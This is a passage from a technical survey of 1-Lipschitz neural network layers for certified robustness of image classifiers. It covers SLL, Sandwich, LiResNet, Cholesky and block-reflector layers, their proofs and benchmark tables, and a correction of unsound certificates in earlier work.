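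Meunier and colleagues suspected that something similar happens in CPL networks. Their smallest CPL network beat a 10-layer SOC network by only 0.3 to 2.7 points in CRA on CIFAR-10 at the three usual radii, but by more than 10 points in accuracy under a ten-step attack of size 0.8. They suggest that the CPL network's true Lipschitz constant is below 1, which would make its certified radii smaller than they could be. But a ten-step attack is fairly weak, so part of the gap may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed.

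The theorem also covers only one hidden layer inside each residual block, while most ordinary residual networks have two or more. In *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) wrote a larger matrix inequality for blocks with several hidden layers and used Gershgorin's theorem to turn it into limits on individual weights. These limits were so strict that they suppressed the nonlinear part and made the block act like a linear map.

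The larger inequality is already too strict for some residual blocks, which add a correction to an unchanged copy of their input, even before Gershgorin's theorem is applied. They blamed the looseness of the theorem instead. When the target constant is 1, the slopes lie between 0 and 1, and the residual block has more than one inner layer, the matrix's top-left block is zero. This forces the other blocks in the same row to be zero, which removes the correction. The two terms in that row can cancel only with a single inner layer, because only then do they fall in the same block.

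One of these residual layers has a symmetric Jacobian, so it cannot rotate the plane by a quarter turn. But a chain of linear steps of this kind can produce every 1-Lipschitz linear map on d-dimensional space, although Meunier and colleagues state in an appendix that some are out of reach. Each step can multiply by any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, which includes every reflection. Any square matrix of norm at most 1 is an orthogonal matrix times a symmetric one with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and any d × d orthogonal matrix is a product of at most d reflections. So d + 1 steps are always enough. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so this argument does not show what a network of practical depth can do.

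### Training

Spectral normalisation and CPL use the same T. The matrix inequality guarantees that both kinds of layer are 1-Lipschitz, but it does not show which will be easier to train. Gradients can fade in deep networks with spectral normalisation, which lacks CPL's residual connection. Meunier and colleagues trained CPL networks of up to 1,000 convolutional layers without batch normalisation or gradient clipping. The deepest needed a few epochs before they began to improve, and the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

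The inequality also doesn't distinguish between the orthogonal layers. BCOP, the Cayley layer and SOC all have T = I, although they differ in training time, padding and the matrices they can represent. They all satisfy WᵀW = I, but most of the work in designing them went into finding a convolution that does so.

Among the choices of T, only the spectral one requires computing a norm accurately. For CPL, Meunier and colleagues ran one round of power iteration per training step and 100 rounds before computing certificates.

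They also ran an experiment without the constraint, replacing 2/‖W‖₂² with a fixed step size so that nothing enforced WᵀW ⪯ T. With a step size of 1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.1%, compared with 75.6% to 78.5% for their certified networks. Accuracy under attack at 36/255 was 61.5%, but the network had no certificate because its Lipschitz constant was unknown.

### Sorting activations

The plain layer can precede any 1-Lipschitz activation, including GroupSort. The residual layer needs a slope-restricted σ, which rules out GroupSort, as Araujo and colleagues point out. The guarantee fails with MaxMin. For example, when W = T = I and b = 0, the layer is h(x) = x − 2·MaxMin(x). It sends (0, 3) to (−6, 3) and (1, 2) to (−3, 0), tripling the distance between them from √2 to 3√2. From the first input to the second, the first coordinate rises by 1 while the first output of MaxMin falls by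 1, which slope restriction does not allow.

The theorem covers the residual layer that Murari and colleagues used to compute MaxMin from a single ReLU, and with T = 1 it gives the correct Lipschitz constant of 1. But the bound depends on how MaxMin is written. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, wrote it with two ReLUs and found that the corresponding semidefinite program certifies a bound of only √2.

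They avoided the problem with constraints designed for sorting, which use two facts: sorting never increases distances, and it keeps the sum of each group unchanged. For a network W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ in which φ is GroupSort, their condition for a Lipschitz constant of √ρ is

W₂ᵀW₂ ⪯ T and W₁ᵀTW₁ ⪯ ρI.

The inequality from 2023 reappears here, but T has a different form. Within each sorted group, all its diagonal entries are equal and so are all its off-diagonal entries, and the diagonal ones are at least as large. If the inputs to φ change by a and its outputs by s, the two facts about sorting give sᵀTs ≤ aᵀTa. For an input change d, we have a = W₁d, and therefore

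‖W₂s‖² ≤ sᵀTs ≤ aᵀTa ≤ ρ‖d‖².

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) characterises all the quadratic constraints satisfied by the Householder activation, of which MaxMin is a special case. It expresses the activation as an affine transformation of ReLU and derives the constraints from ReLU's.

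## 2023–2025: new layers derived from the inequality

Any formula for a diagonal T that satisfies WᵀW ⪯ T gives a new 1-Lipschitz layer. Araujo and colleagues used this to design the SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL). It extends AOL's row sums by giving each hidden unit i a positive weight qᵢ, which training adjusts along with W:

Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WᵀW|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ.

The layer is the residual formula x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b) with this T. If all the weights are equal, T is the same as AOL's.

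### Learned weights in Gershgorin's theorem

The proof that this T satisfies the inequality has three steps:

1. Let Q be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/qᵢ. The matrix Q(T − WᵀW)Q⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as T − WᵀW. It still contains T, but entry (i, j) of WᵀW is now multiplied by qⱼ/qᵢ.
2. In row i of the new matrix, the diagonal entry is Tᵢᵢ − (WᵀW)ᵢᵢ. By the formula for T, this equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row, so the matrix is diagonally dominant.
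3. Gershgorin's theorem then rules out negative eigenvalues, so WᵀW ⪯ T.

In the earlier two-by-two example, W has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and WᵀW has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). T depends on q only through the ratio r = q₂/q₁, and the formula gives T = diag(1 + r, 2 + 1/r).

| r | T | Same choice as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | diag(1.707, 3.414) | The diagonal T that brings the scaled matrix closest to orthogonal |
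| 1 | diag(2, 3) | AOL |
| 1.618 | diag(2.618, 2.618) | Spectral normalisation and CPL |

For every r, T − WᵀW has rows (r, −1) and (−1, 1/r), so its determinant is zero. Lowering either entry of T alone would therefore break the inequality.

For some W, no choice of weights in the SLL formula gives the best T. In the icosahedron example, T = 2I was best, while AOL's row sums were all 3.236. The SLL formula uses only the absolute values of the entries of WᵀW, so its T must also satisfy the inequality for the matrix of those absolute values. Applying that inequality to a vector of ones shows that the diagonal entries of T average at least 3.236, whatever the weights.

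With ReLU, the extra variables qᵢ add no functions beyond those the residual layer can already represent with AOL's T, although Araujo and colleagues expected them to make the layer more expressive. Multiplying column i of W by qᵢ and then using AOL's T gives the same scaled matrix WT^(−1/2). In the example, multiplying the second column by 1.618 and applying AOL gives the spectrally normalised matrix, with rows (0.618, 0.618) and (0, 0.618). With ReLU, the extra variables can help only by changing how training proceeds. With tanh or the sigmoid, they can also add functions, because scaling the input of those activations does not scale the output by the same factor.

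### Results for SLL and their correction

The largest network, SLL X-Large, had 120 convolutional and 15 fully connected layers. Like CPL XL, it had 236 million parameters, but it took 105 seconds per epoch instead of 163, partly because SLL needs no power iteration. Certifying the TinyImageNet validation images took 8 seconds on four graphics processors, compared with 41 minutes for Huang and colleagues' local bounds.

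The training loss was cross-entropy with a temperature of 0.25 and an offset of 1.5√2, the margin for a certified radius of 1.5. The published CRA on CIFAR-10 was higher than AOL's at all four radii, including 27.3% against 23.7% at ε = 1.

These certificates were unsound because the program computed qⱼ/(qᵢ + 10⁻⁶) instead of qⱼ/qᵢ to avoid dividing by zero. This makes T too small, so the layer can stretch distances. Take a single hidden unit with W = 1 and b = 0, for which the correct layer is x − 2ReLU(x). If q = 1, the program's version has slope −1.000002 for positive x, which is almost harmless. If q = 10⁻⁶, then T = 1/2 and the slope is −3.

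Kai Hu, who had led the work on EMMA, reported the fault by email, and Araujo and colleagues published an erratum in October 2023 in which they tried two remedies. The first keeps the faulty formula for training but uses the correct one to evaluate the trained network. The second replaces each qᵢ with an exponential, which is always positive and needs no added constant. Hu suggested a third, adding the constant to both qⱼ and qᵢ, which is valid because it only changes the weights.

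The table shows the corrected results with exponential weights. The first remedy gave values within about 1 point of these.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AOL Large | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL X-Large, as first published | 73.3% | 65.8% | 58.4% | 51.3% | 27.3% |
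| CIFAR-10, SLL Small, corrected | 71.5% | 62.8% | 53.7% | 45.2% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL Medium, corrected | 72.2% | 63.7% | 54.7% | 46.1% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL Large, corrected | 72.6% | 64.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL X-Large, corrected | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-100, AOL Large | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL X-Large, as first published | 46.5% | 36.5% | 29.0% | 23.3% | 10.4% |
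| CIFAR-100, SLL Small, corrected | 45.8% | 34.8% | 26.5% | 20.2% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL Medium, corrected | 46.8% | 35.8% | 27.3% | 21.0% | 7.7% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL Large, corrected | 47.2% | 36.2% | 27.8% | 21.5% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL X-Large, corrected | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% | 8.3% |

On CIFAR-10, SLL X-Large still beats AOL Large by 0.8 points at ε = 36/255 but loses to it at the three larger radii. On CIFAR-100, SLL X-Large leads at every radius, though only by half a point at ε = 1.

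The correction also removes most of the apparent benefit of size. At ε = 1 on CIFAR-10, going from Small to X-Large originally added 6.9 points of CRA, but now adds only 1.2. The fault had inflated CRA by about 1 point for the 27-layer Small network and by almost 7 for the 135-layer X-Large. We would expect this if each layer stretched distances a little and the excess compounded with depth. The inflation also suggests that training had driven some of the weights close to zero, since the fault hardly matters otherwise.

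Testing with attacks did not reveal the problem. The original X-Large network classified 39.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at ε = 1. That was well above the claimed 27.3%, so the two figures looked consistent.

The loss makes it harder to attribute the remaining advantage to the layer. In the original experiments, raising the offset from √2 to 2√2 lowered X-Large's clean accuracy from 75.3% to 71.6% and raised its reported CRA at ε = 1 from 16.3% to 29.6%. The fault affects these CRA figures, but a change this large shows that the comparison with AOL depends heavily on tuning.

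### A condition for more general layers

The residual layer is one case of a wider family,

h(x) = Hx + Gσ(Wᵀx + b),

in which H carries the input directly to the output and G carries the outputs of the hidden units. Araujo and colleagues proved that h is 1-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix Λ with no negative entries satisfies

[ I − HᵀH, −HᵀG − WΛ ; −GᵀH − ΛWᵀ, 2Λ − GᵀG ] ⪰ 0,

where σ is slope-restricted and A ⪰ B means B ⪯ A.

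Let d be the difference between two inputs, a = Wᵀd the change in the inputs to the activations, and s the change in their outputs. Multiplying the matrix on both sides by the stacked vector (d, s) gives

‖Hd + Gs‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 2sᵀΛ(a − s).

The last product is nonnegative because the activation is slope-restricted, so the output changes by no more than the input does. Setting H = I, G = −2WT⁻¹ and Λ = 2T⁻¹ reduces the condition to WᵀW ⪯ T.

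If H = 0, the layer is an ordinary network with one hidden layer. Eliminating the top-left block, which is now I, turns the condition into

GᵀG + ΛWᵀWΛ ⪯ 2Λ.

The condition therefore limits the weights on the two sides of the activation jointly, so weights on one side can be large if those on the other side are small or act in different directions. The |x| network has Wᵀ equal to the column (1, −1) and G equal to the row (1, 1). With Λ = I, the two terms on the left are the matrices with rows (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), (−1, 1). They add up to 2I, so the condition certifies the correct constant of 1, although each weight matrix has norm √2.

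### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, found a formula that always uses the whole budget. Their Sandwich layer computes

√2·AᵀΨσ(√2·Ψ⁻¹Bx + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. In the notation above, G = √2·AᵀΨ and Wᵀ = √2·Ψ⁻¹B. Choosing Λ = Ψ² gives

GᵀG + ΛWᵀWΛ = 2Ψ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)Ψ = 2Ψ² = 2Λ,

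so the layer is 1-Lipschitz for every permitted A, B and Ψ.

The Cayley transform for tall matrices turns unrestricted numbers into a matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. The top part of this matrix is Aᵀ and the bottom part is Bᵀ. The entries of Ψ are exponentials of other unrestricted numbers. Because all these numbers are unrestricted, training can use ordinary gradient steps, without the semidefinite solver that Pauli and colleagues needed in 2020.

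If σ is the identity, the Sandwich layer becomes the linear map 2AᵀB. Wang and Manchester proved that every matrix of norm at most 1 has this form. When A and B are single numbers a and b, the constraint is a² + b² = 1, so a = cos θ and b = sin θ for some angle θ. Then 2ab = sin 2θ, which takes every value from −1 to 1.

Their main theorem is about whole networks. A feed-forward network with slope-restricted activations satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given Lipschitz limit exactly when Sandwich layers can produce it. LipSDP's matrix has nonzero blocks only on its diagonal and directly beside it, and each block on the diagonal must itself be a diagonal matrix. The proof uses this pattern:

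1. A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when it equals PPᵀ for some matrix P. Here P needs only blocks Dₖ on its diagonal and blocks −Vₖ directly below them.
2. The k-th diagonal block of PPᵀ is DₖDₖᵀ + VₖVₖᵀ. It must be diagonal with positive entries, so we can call it Ψₖ².
3. Write Dₖ = ΨₖAₖ and Vₖ = ΨₖBₖ. Step 2 then says that AₖAₖᵀ + BₖBₖᵀ = I, which is the condition in the Sandwich layer.
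4. Comparing the blocks beside the diagonal gives the network's weights, Wₖ = 2Ψₖ⁻¹BₖAₖ₋₁ᵀΨₖ₋₁.

Each weight matrix Wₖ combines a B from its own layer with an A from the layer before. Sandwich layers therefore come from splitting the usual network in the middle of each weight matrix. Wₖ can have a norm well above 1, as long as the neighbouring matrices compensate.

The Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with eigenvalue −1, but this excludes no weight matrices. Replacing Aₖ by AₖO and Bₖ₊₁ by Bₖ₊₁O for an orthogonal matrix O leaves every weight matrix unchanged, and some choice of O always avoids the eigenvalue −1.

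The theorem does not show that Sandwich layers can produce every 1-Lipschitz network, and it does not cover MaxMin. Any looseness in LipSDP, such as that from ignoring the biases, also applies to these layers.

Convolutional Sandwich layers use circular padding and work in the Fourier domain, as the Cayley layer does. For a 32 × 32 image, each layer inverts 544 small complex matrices, one for each of about half the 1,024 frequencies. The other frequencies are redundant because the Fourier transform of real numbers is symmetric. The activation acts on pixels, so each layer must also convert the data back to pixels to apply it, then return to the Fourier domain.

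### How tight the bound is, and results on images

To measure how tight the certified limits are, Wang and Manchester trained networks to fit a square wave. No function with a limited slope can fit the wave's jumps, so training pushes each network to be as steep as its limit allows. The table shows the steepest slope they found as a percentage of the certified limit.

| Certified limit | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
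|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

With a Lipschitz bound of 1, each AOL or orthogonal layer came within 1% of its bound, but the whole networks reached only about three quarters of theirs because their layers' directions of greatest stretch did not line up. The Sandwich network almost reached its certified bound of 1, even though the product of its weight matrices' norms was 65.9.

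They compared accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet under AutoAttack at 36/255. For each kind of layer, they tried Lipschitz limits from 0.5 to 16 and kept the best one.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Parameters | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, orthogonal Large | 52.2% | 42.5% | 48 million | 55 s |
| CIFAR-100, SLL Large | 54.8% | 44.0% | 118 million | 121 s |
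| CIFAR-100, Sandwich Medium | 56.5% | 47.1% | 12 million | 23 s |
| TinyImageNet, orthogonal Medium | 30.9% | 26.0% | 43 million | 89 s |
| TinyImageNet, SLL Medium | 30.3% | 24.6% | 314 million | 363 s |
| TinyImageNet, Sandwich Small | 34.7% | 29.3% | 10 million | 60 s |

The Sandwich networks did better with far fewer parameters, though on CIFAR-10 an SLL network with 41 million parameters was slightly ahead of a Sandwich network with 3 million. With a suitable limit, all the constrained networks except AOL had higher clean accuracy than an ordinary convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At perturbations of 72/255 and 108/255, the smallest limit worked best for all of them except AOL.

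The advantage is smaller for certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network with 26 million parameters reached a CRA of 35.3% at 36/255, 26.3% at 72/255 and 20.3% at 108/255. Wang and Manchester compared it with SLL's figures from before the erratum. Against the corrected figures, the Sandwich network is 0.5 points ahead of SLL Small at the first radius and within 0.2 points at the other two, while SLL X-Large remains ahead at all three.

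On TinyImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters reached 24.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 23.2% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. The erratum has no corrected SLL figures for this dataset, but the fault could only inflate certificates, so correcting it is unlikely to close the gap.

Both sets of certified results on CIFAR-100 use last-layer normalisation, which scales each class's final weights to length 1. Each score is then 1-Lipschitz, but the list of scores as a whole may not be. A valid certificate therefore has to divide the margin by either a constant computed for each pair of classes or the safe value of 2.

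### Sorting activations in deep networks

SLL and Sandwich layers cannot use GroupSort because both rely on slope-restricted activations. Pauli and colleagues introduced quadratic constraints for sorting that do cover GroupSort, but these are meant for estimating the Lipschitz constants of existing networks, such as GloRo networks with MaxMin, whose layers have no fixed norm. Networks whose layers are all exactly orthogonal don't need this estimate, because their constant is already known to be 1.

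For the Householder activation, Pauli and colleagues constrain the component of each group perpendicular to the learned vector v, instead of the group's sum. The reflection never changes this component. For MaxMin, it is proportional to the sum of the pair, so the two constraints agree.

For a deep network, the inequality has the same form as LipSDP's, but the new constraints replace slope restriction. With MaxMin, it has one unknown per neuron, as LipSDP does. The table compares ℓ2 bounds for MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The first column of numbers gives a lower bound, which is the steepest slope among 200,000 random inputs. The other columns give upper bounds.

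| Network | Steepest slope found | New constraints | MaxMin rewritten with ReLUs | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units each | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 5 layers, 64 units each | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 64 units each | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 64 units each | 524 | 22,842 | — | 84,384 |

For the smallest network, a search over every way of sorting the pairs gave an upper bound of 22.0, so the new bound is at most slightly too high. Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs gave worse bounds than the simple product on the three networks in the table for which it finished, but better bounds on wider 2-layer networks. It was faster than the new constraints on the two smaller networks in the table, but on the 8-layer one it took 1,426 seconds, while the new constraints took 116.

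At 18 layers, the new bound is about a quarter of the product but still 44 times the steepest slope found at random inputs. Random inputs can miss steeper places, so the true gap may be smaller. Pauli and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it is difficult to apply to large networks.

### Residual blocks with several inner layers

SLL allows only one hidden layer inside each residual block. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove this restriction. Its block computes Ax + Bw, where w is the output of a chain of inner layers with weights C₁, …, Cₙ. The block's matrix inequality resembles LipSDP's, but the matrix has extra terms in two corners because the shortcut Ax connects the input directly to the output.

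In their earlier attempt, the shortcut copied the input exactly, which forces the correction to be zero when the Lipschitz limit is 1. The new method replaces the exact copy with a learned matrix A whose norm stays strictly below the limit. It computes A = W_A(I + W_AᵀW_A)^(−1/2) from an unrestricted matrix W_A, which turns each singular value s of W_A into s/√(1 + s²). The block can therefore pass on a nearly exact copy of its input, but never an exact one.

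To satisfy the rest of the inequality, Juston and colleagues write its matrix as LDLᵀ. In this factorisation, L is a lower triangular matrix with identity blocks on its diagonal, and D consists of separate blocks D₁, …, Dₙ₊₁. The whole matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when none of these blocks has one. For a limit of 1 and multipliers fixed at 1, the blocks follow one from another:

D₁ = I − AᵀA, and Dⱼ₊₁ = 2I − CⱼDⱼ⁻¹Cⱼᵀ for all but the last block.

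The method constructs weights with the same recursion that ECLipsE uses to estimate Lipschitz constants. At each step, a formula turns an unrestricted matrix into a Cⱼ small enough to keep the next block positive. The last step does the same for B. The method replaces the matrix square roots in these formulas with triangular Cholesky factors, which take about an eighth of the operations and still let the network represent all the same functions.

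However, the published formula for the last block is wrong. The last row of L contains a sum of two terms, one from the shortcut and one from Cₙ. The proof has to square this sum, but it omits the cross terms. As a result, the formula permits blocks that are not 1-Lipschitz.

A block with scalar weights shows this. Take A = 0.6, C₁ = 0.8, C₂ = 1 and B = 0.6, with ReLU and no biases. Then D₁ = 0.64 and D₂ = 1, and the published formula gives D₃ = 0.235, so the block passes. But for positive x, the block computes 0.6x + 0.6 × 0.8x = 1.08x, which has slope 1.08. Including the cross terms gives D₃ = −0.665, so the block correctly fails.

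The method also has a version for ordinary feed-forward networks, which have no shortcut, so the cross terms vanish and the construction is valid. Juston and colleagues claim that their weights cover everything the semidefinite program allows, but fixing the multipliers at 1 excludes some networks. With ReLU this excludes no functions, because rescaling the neurons has the same effect as changing the multipliers. With tanh it excludes some functions, such as the 1-Lipschitz function 2·tanh(x/2), which, written with one hidden unit, satisfies LipSDP with a multiplier of 4 but not with a multiplier of 1. Sandwich layers can vary the multipliers through the matrix Ψ.

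The experiments used 121 classification datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI), most of them tables of measurements rather than images. Every network had four hidden layers, with widths from 32 to 512. The paper reports accuracy gains of 3% to 13% over SLL. At 72/255, average CRA was 52.9% for the residual version and 49.8% for SLL. If the code follows the published formula, the certificates behind the 52.9% figure may be unsound, so the gain in CRA is not established, but clean accuracy is unaffected because it does not depend on the certificate.

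Even on the reported figures, Sandwich layers did best overall. Their clean accuracy averaged 72.2%, the same as the feed-forward version of the new method and 2 points above the residual version. Their CRA at 72/255 averaged 55.9%, compared with 42.9% for the feed-forward version.

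## 2023–2026: larger networks, more data and ImageNet

Researchers tested most of these layers with different networks, losses and training times, so the published scores do not show which layer works best. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven layers with the same computing time for each. Other researchers made the networks deeper and wider, added generated images to the training data, and brought deterministic certificates to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

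### Seven layers under the same time budget

The comparison covered BCOP, Cayley, SOC, LOT, AOL, CPL and SLL. Prach and colleagues tested each layer in the same convolutional architecture with MaxMin activations, using the same optimiser and margin loss. The networks had between 1.5 million and 100 million parameters and trained for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics card. Because the training time was fixed instead of the number of epochs, networks with slower layers processed fewer images. For each layer, size and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay, and kept the one with the highest CRA at 36/255 on held-out training images. They also measured the time and memory each layer needed during and after training.

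The table shows the best CRA at 36/255 that each layer reached in 24 hours at any size. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than the other three datasets.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | — |
| SLL | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
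| AOL | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

The second-largest network usually beat the largest, which completed fewer epochs in the same time. The largest LOT network did not fit into 80 GB of memory.

After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions because they store a finished kernel. CPL and SLL need two convolutions per layer, and SOC needs several more. During training, CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC took about three times as long, while Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower still. Prach and colleagues therefore recommend CPL in general, SOC when there is plenty of computing time, and AOL or BCOP when the trained network has to be fast.

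They suggest that layers do better if they start out close to copying their input. CPL, SLL and SOC all contain such a copy, and AOL and LOT start training as the identity, whereas BCOP and Cayley do neither. SLL fits this explanation poorly, since LOT beat it on all three datasets where both ran. The results also suggest that neither fading gradients nor speed was decisive. CPL shrinks some gradients but still beat the exactly orthogonal Cayley and BCOP layers, and SOC and LOT are slow but did well.

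All the tuning aimed at a radius of 36/255, so the ranking may not hold at larger radii, where AOL had earlier done best.

### Linear residual blocks

Residual connections make ordinary networks easier to train at great depth, but they loosen the product bound that GloRo uses. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the block x + g(x) has a constant of at most 1 + K, which it reaches only if the change in g(x) points the same way as the change in x. Hu and colleagues argued in their 2023 ImageNet paper that this is unlikely, because random directions in high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the two changes were always perpendicular, the constant would be at most √(1 + K²). For 18 blocks with K = 0.1, the product bound would then be 5.6 instead of 1.09, making the certified radius about five times too small.

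LiResNet, short for Linear ResNet, uses the linear block x + Conv(x), followed by MaxMin. The block is equivalent to a single convolution, whose kernel is that of Conv with 1 added to the central weight connecting each channel to itself. Power iteration can therefore estimate the block's norm directly. With one channel, for example, the kernel (0.1, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), whose norm is 0.7. Bounding the two branches separately would give 1.7.

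A plain convolution can compute the same functions, but the residual form trains better in deep networks. The table gives CRA on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 for networks with 256 channels, all trained with the EMMA loss.

| Blocks | Plain convolutions | Ordinary residual blocks | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

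LiResNet, too, stopped improving with extra depth, reaching 66.9% CRA with both 30 and 36 blocks. Widening the 12-block network from 64 to 512 channels raised CRA from 64.6% to 66.9%.

Hu and colleagues also put SLL layers into the 12-block, 512-channel network. CRA fell to 59.5%, so they attributed the strong results of SLL X-Large mainly to its 236 million parameters.

On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% CRA at 36/255, the first deterministic result on that dataset. Its first layer turns each 14 × 14 block of pixels into one position of a 16 × 16 feature map, which keeps the later layers small. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute. Hu and colleagues reported that BCOP, Cayley and SOC did not easily fit into memory at this image size.

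Having many classes was a separate difficulty. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet on subsets of ImageNet with different numbers of classes. When the number rose from 100 to 1,000, an ordinary network lost about 10 points of accuracy, while a network trained for certificates at ε = 1 lost about 30 points of both clean accuracy and CRA. Certificates at radius ε require points that the network labels differently to lie at least 2ε apart, and Hu and colleagues suggest that this separation becomes harder to achieve as the number of boundaries grows.

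### Cholesky layers and generated images

LiResNet's larger versions still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training images completely. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, took this as a sign that certified networks need more capacity. They added eight fully connected layers of 2,048 units each near the output, and made the weights orthogonal with a Cholesky factorisation:

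1. Add the identity to an unrestricted square matrix V to get B = I + V.
2. Compute the Cholesky factor of BBᵀ, which is the lower triangular matrix C with CCᵀ = BBᵀ and a positive diagonal.
3. Solve CW = B for W.

Then WWᵀ = C⁻¹BBᵀC⁻ᵀ = I. For example, if B has rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), then C has rows (5, 0) and (4, 3), and W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The Gram–Schmidt process gives the same matrix by scaling the first row to length 1 and removing its direction from the second. An epoch took 32 seconds with these layers, 38 with the Cayley transform and 51 with the matrix exponential. The convolutions kept GloRo's regularisation because orthogonalising them would have required Fourier transforms.

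The next table shows how CRA at 36/255 rose as Hu and colleagues made successive changes. The "neck" is the part of the network that turns the feature map into a single vector.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, trained with some generated images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight ordinary dense layers added | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Cholesky orthogonalisation in the neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
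| Cholesky layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Better generated images, and more of them | 78.1% | 50.1% |

Using sixteen dense layers instead of eight would have added only another 0.3 to 0.4 points. Including dense layers mattered more than which kind was used. In the final network on CIFAR-10, the matrix exponential also reached 78.1%, the Cayley transform 77.2% and ordinary layers with GloRo regularisation 77.0%. Sandwich layers reached 76.1%, SLL 75.6% and AOL 75.4%.

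The last row understates the contribution of generated images, because the network in the first row was already trained on some. When Hu and colleagues trained the final network on real images alone, CRA was 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 39.0% on CIFAR-100, so generated images added 8.9 and 11.1 points. LiResNet had reached 66.9% and 38.3% without generated images, so the new layers added only 2.3 and 0.7 points on real images.

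The images came from diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Hu and colleagues trained one on each dataset's training set and had it produce images for given labels. A separate classifier scored how well each image matched its label, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. Each training batch contained three generated images for every real one. CRA on CIFAR-10 was 76.5% with equal numbers of each and 75.4% with generated images only, so the real images still helped.

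Hu and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. A 1-Lipschitz network has limited capacity and can waste it on outliers and images close to a decision boundary. In their experiments, training accuracy rose faster on the generated images, which supports this explanation but does not prove it.

The classifier used for filtering had been pre-trained on 940 million other images, so the method drew indirectly on outside data. The effect was small, since filtering added only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

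On ImageNet, the new layers and two million generated images together raised CRA from 35.0% to 38.3%.

### BRONet and the block reflector

Orthogonal convolutions reached ImageNet in 2025 with BRONet, the network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Its layers use the matrix

Q = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is an unrestricted matrix with fewer columns than rows. The columns must be linearly independent so that VᵀV has an inverse.

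Write P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This is the symmetric projector that keeps the part of a vector lying in the space spanned by V's columns, so P² = P. Therefore

QᵀQ = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

Q flips the sign of the part of a vector that lies in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, −1), Q swaps the two coordinates. A square V would be useless, because its columns would span the whole space and Q would be −I whatever the weights.

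The formula resembles the residual layer of Araujo and colleagues, x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), with W = V, T = VᵀV and no activation or bias. This T is usually not diagonal, which can break the residual layer's guarantee. BRONet avoids the problem by applying its activation after the linear layer. For an input change d, with a = Vᵀd, the squared length of the output change is then

‖d‖² − 4aᵀT⁻¹a + 4aᵀT⁻¹VᵀVT⁻¹a = ‖d‖²,

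since the last two terms cancel exactly.

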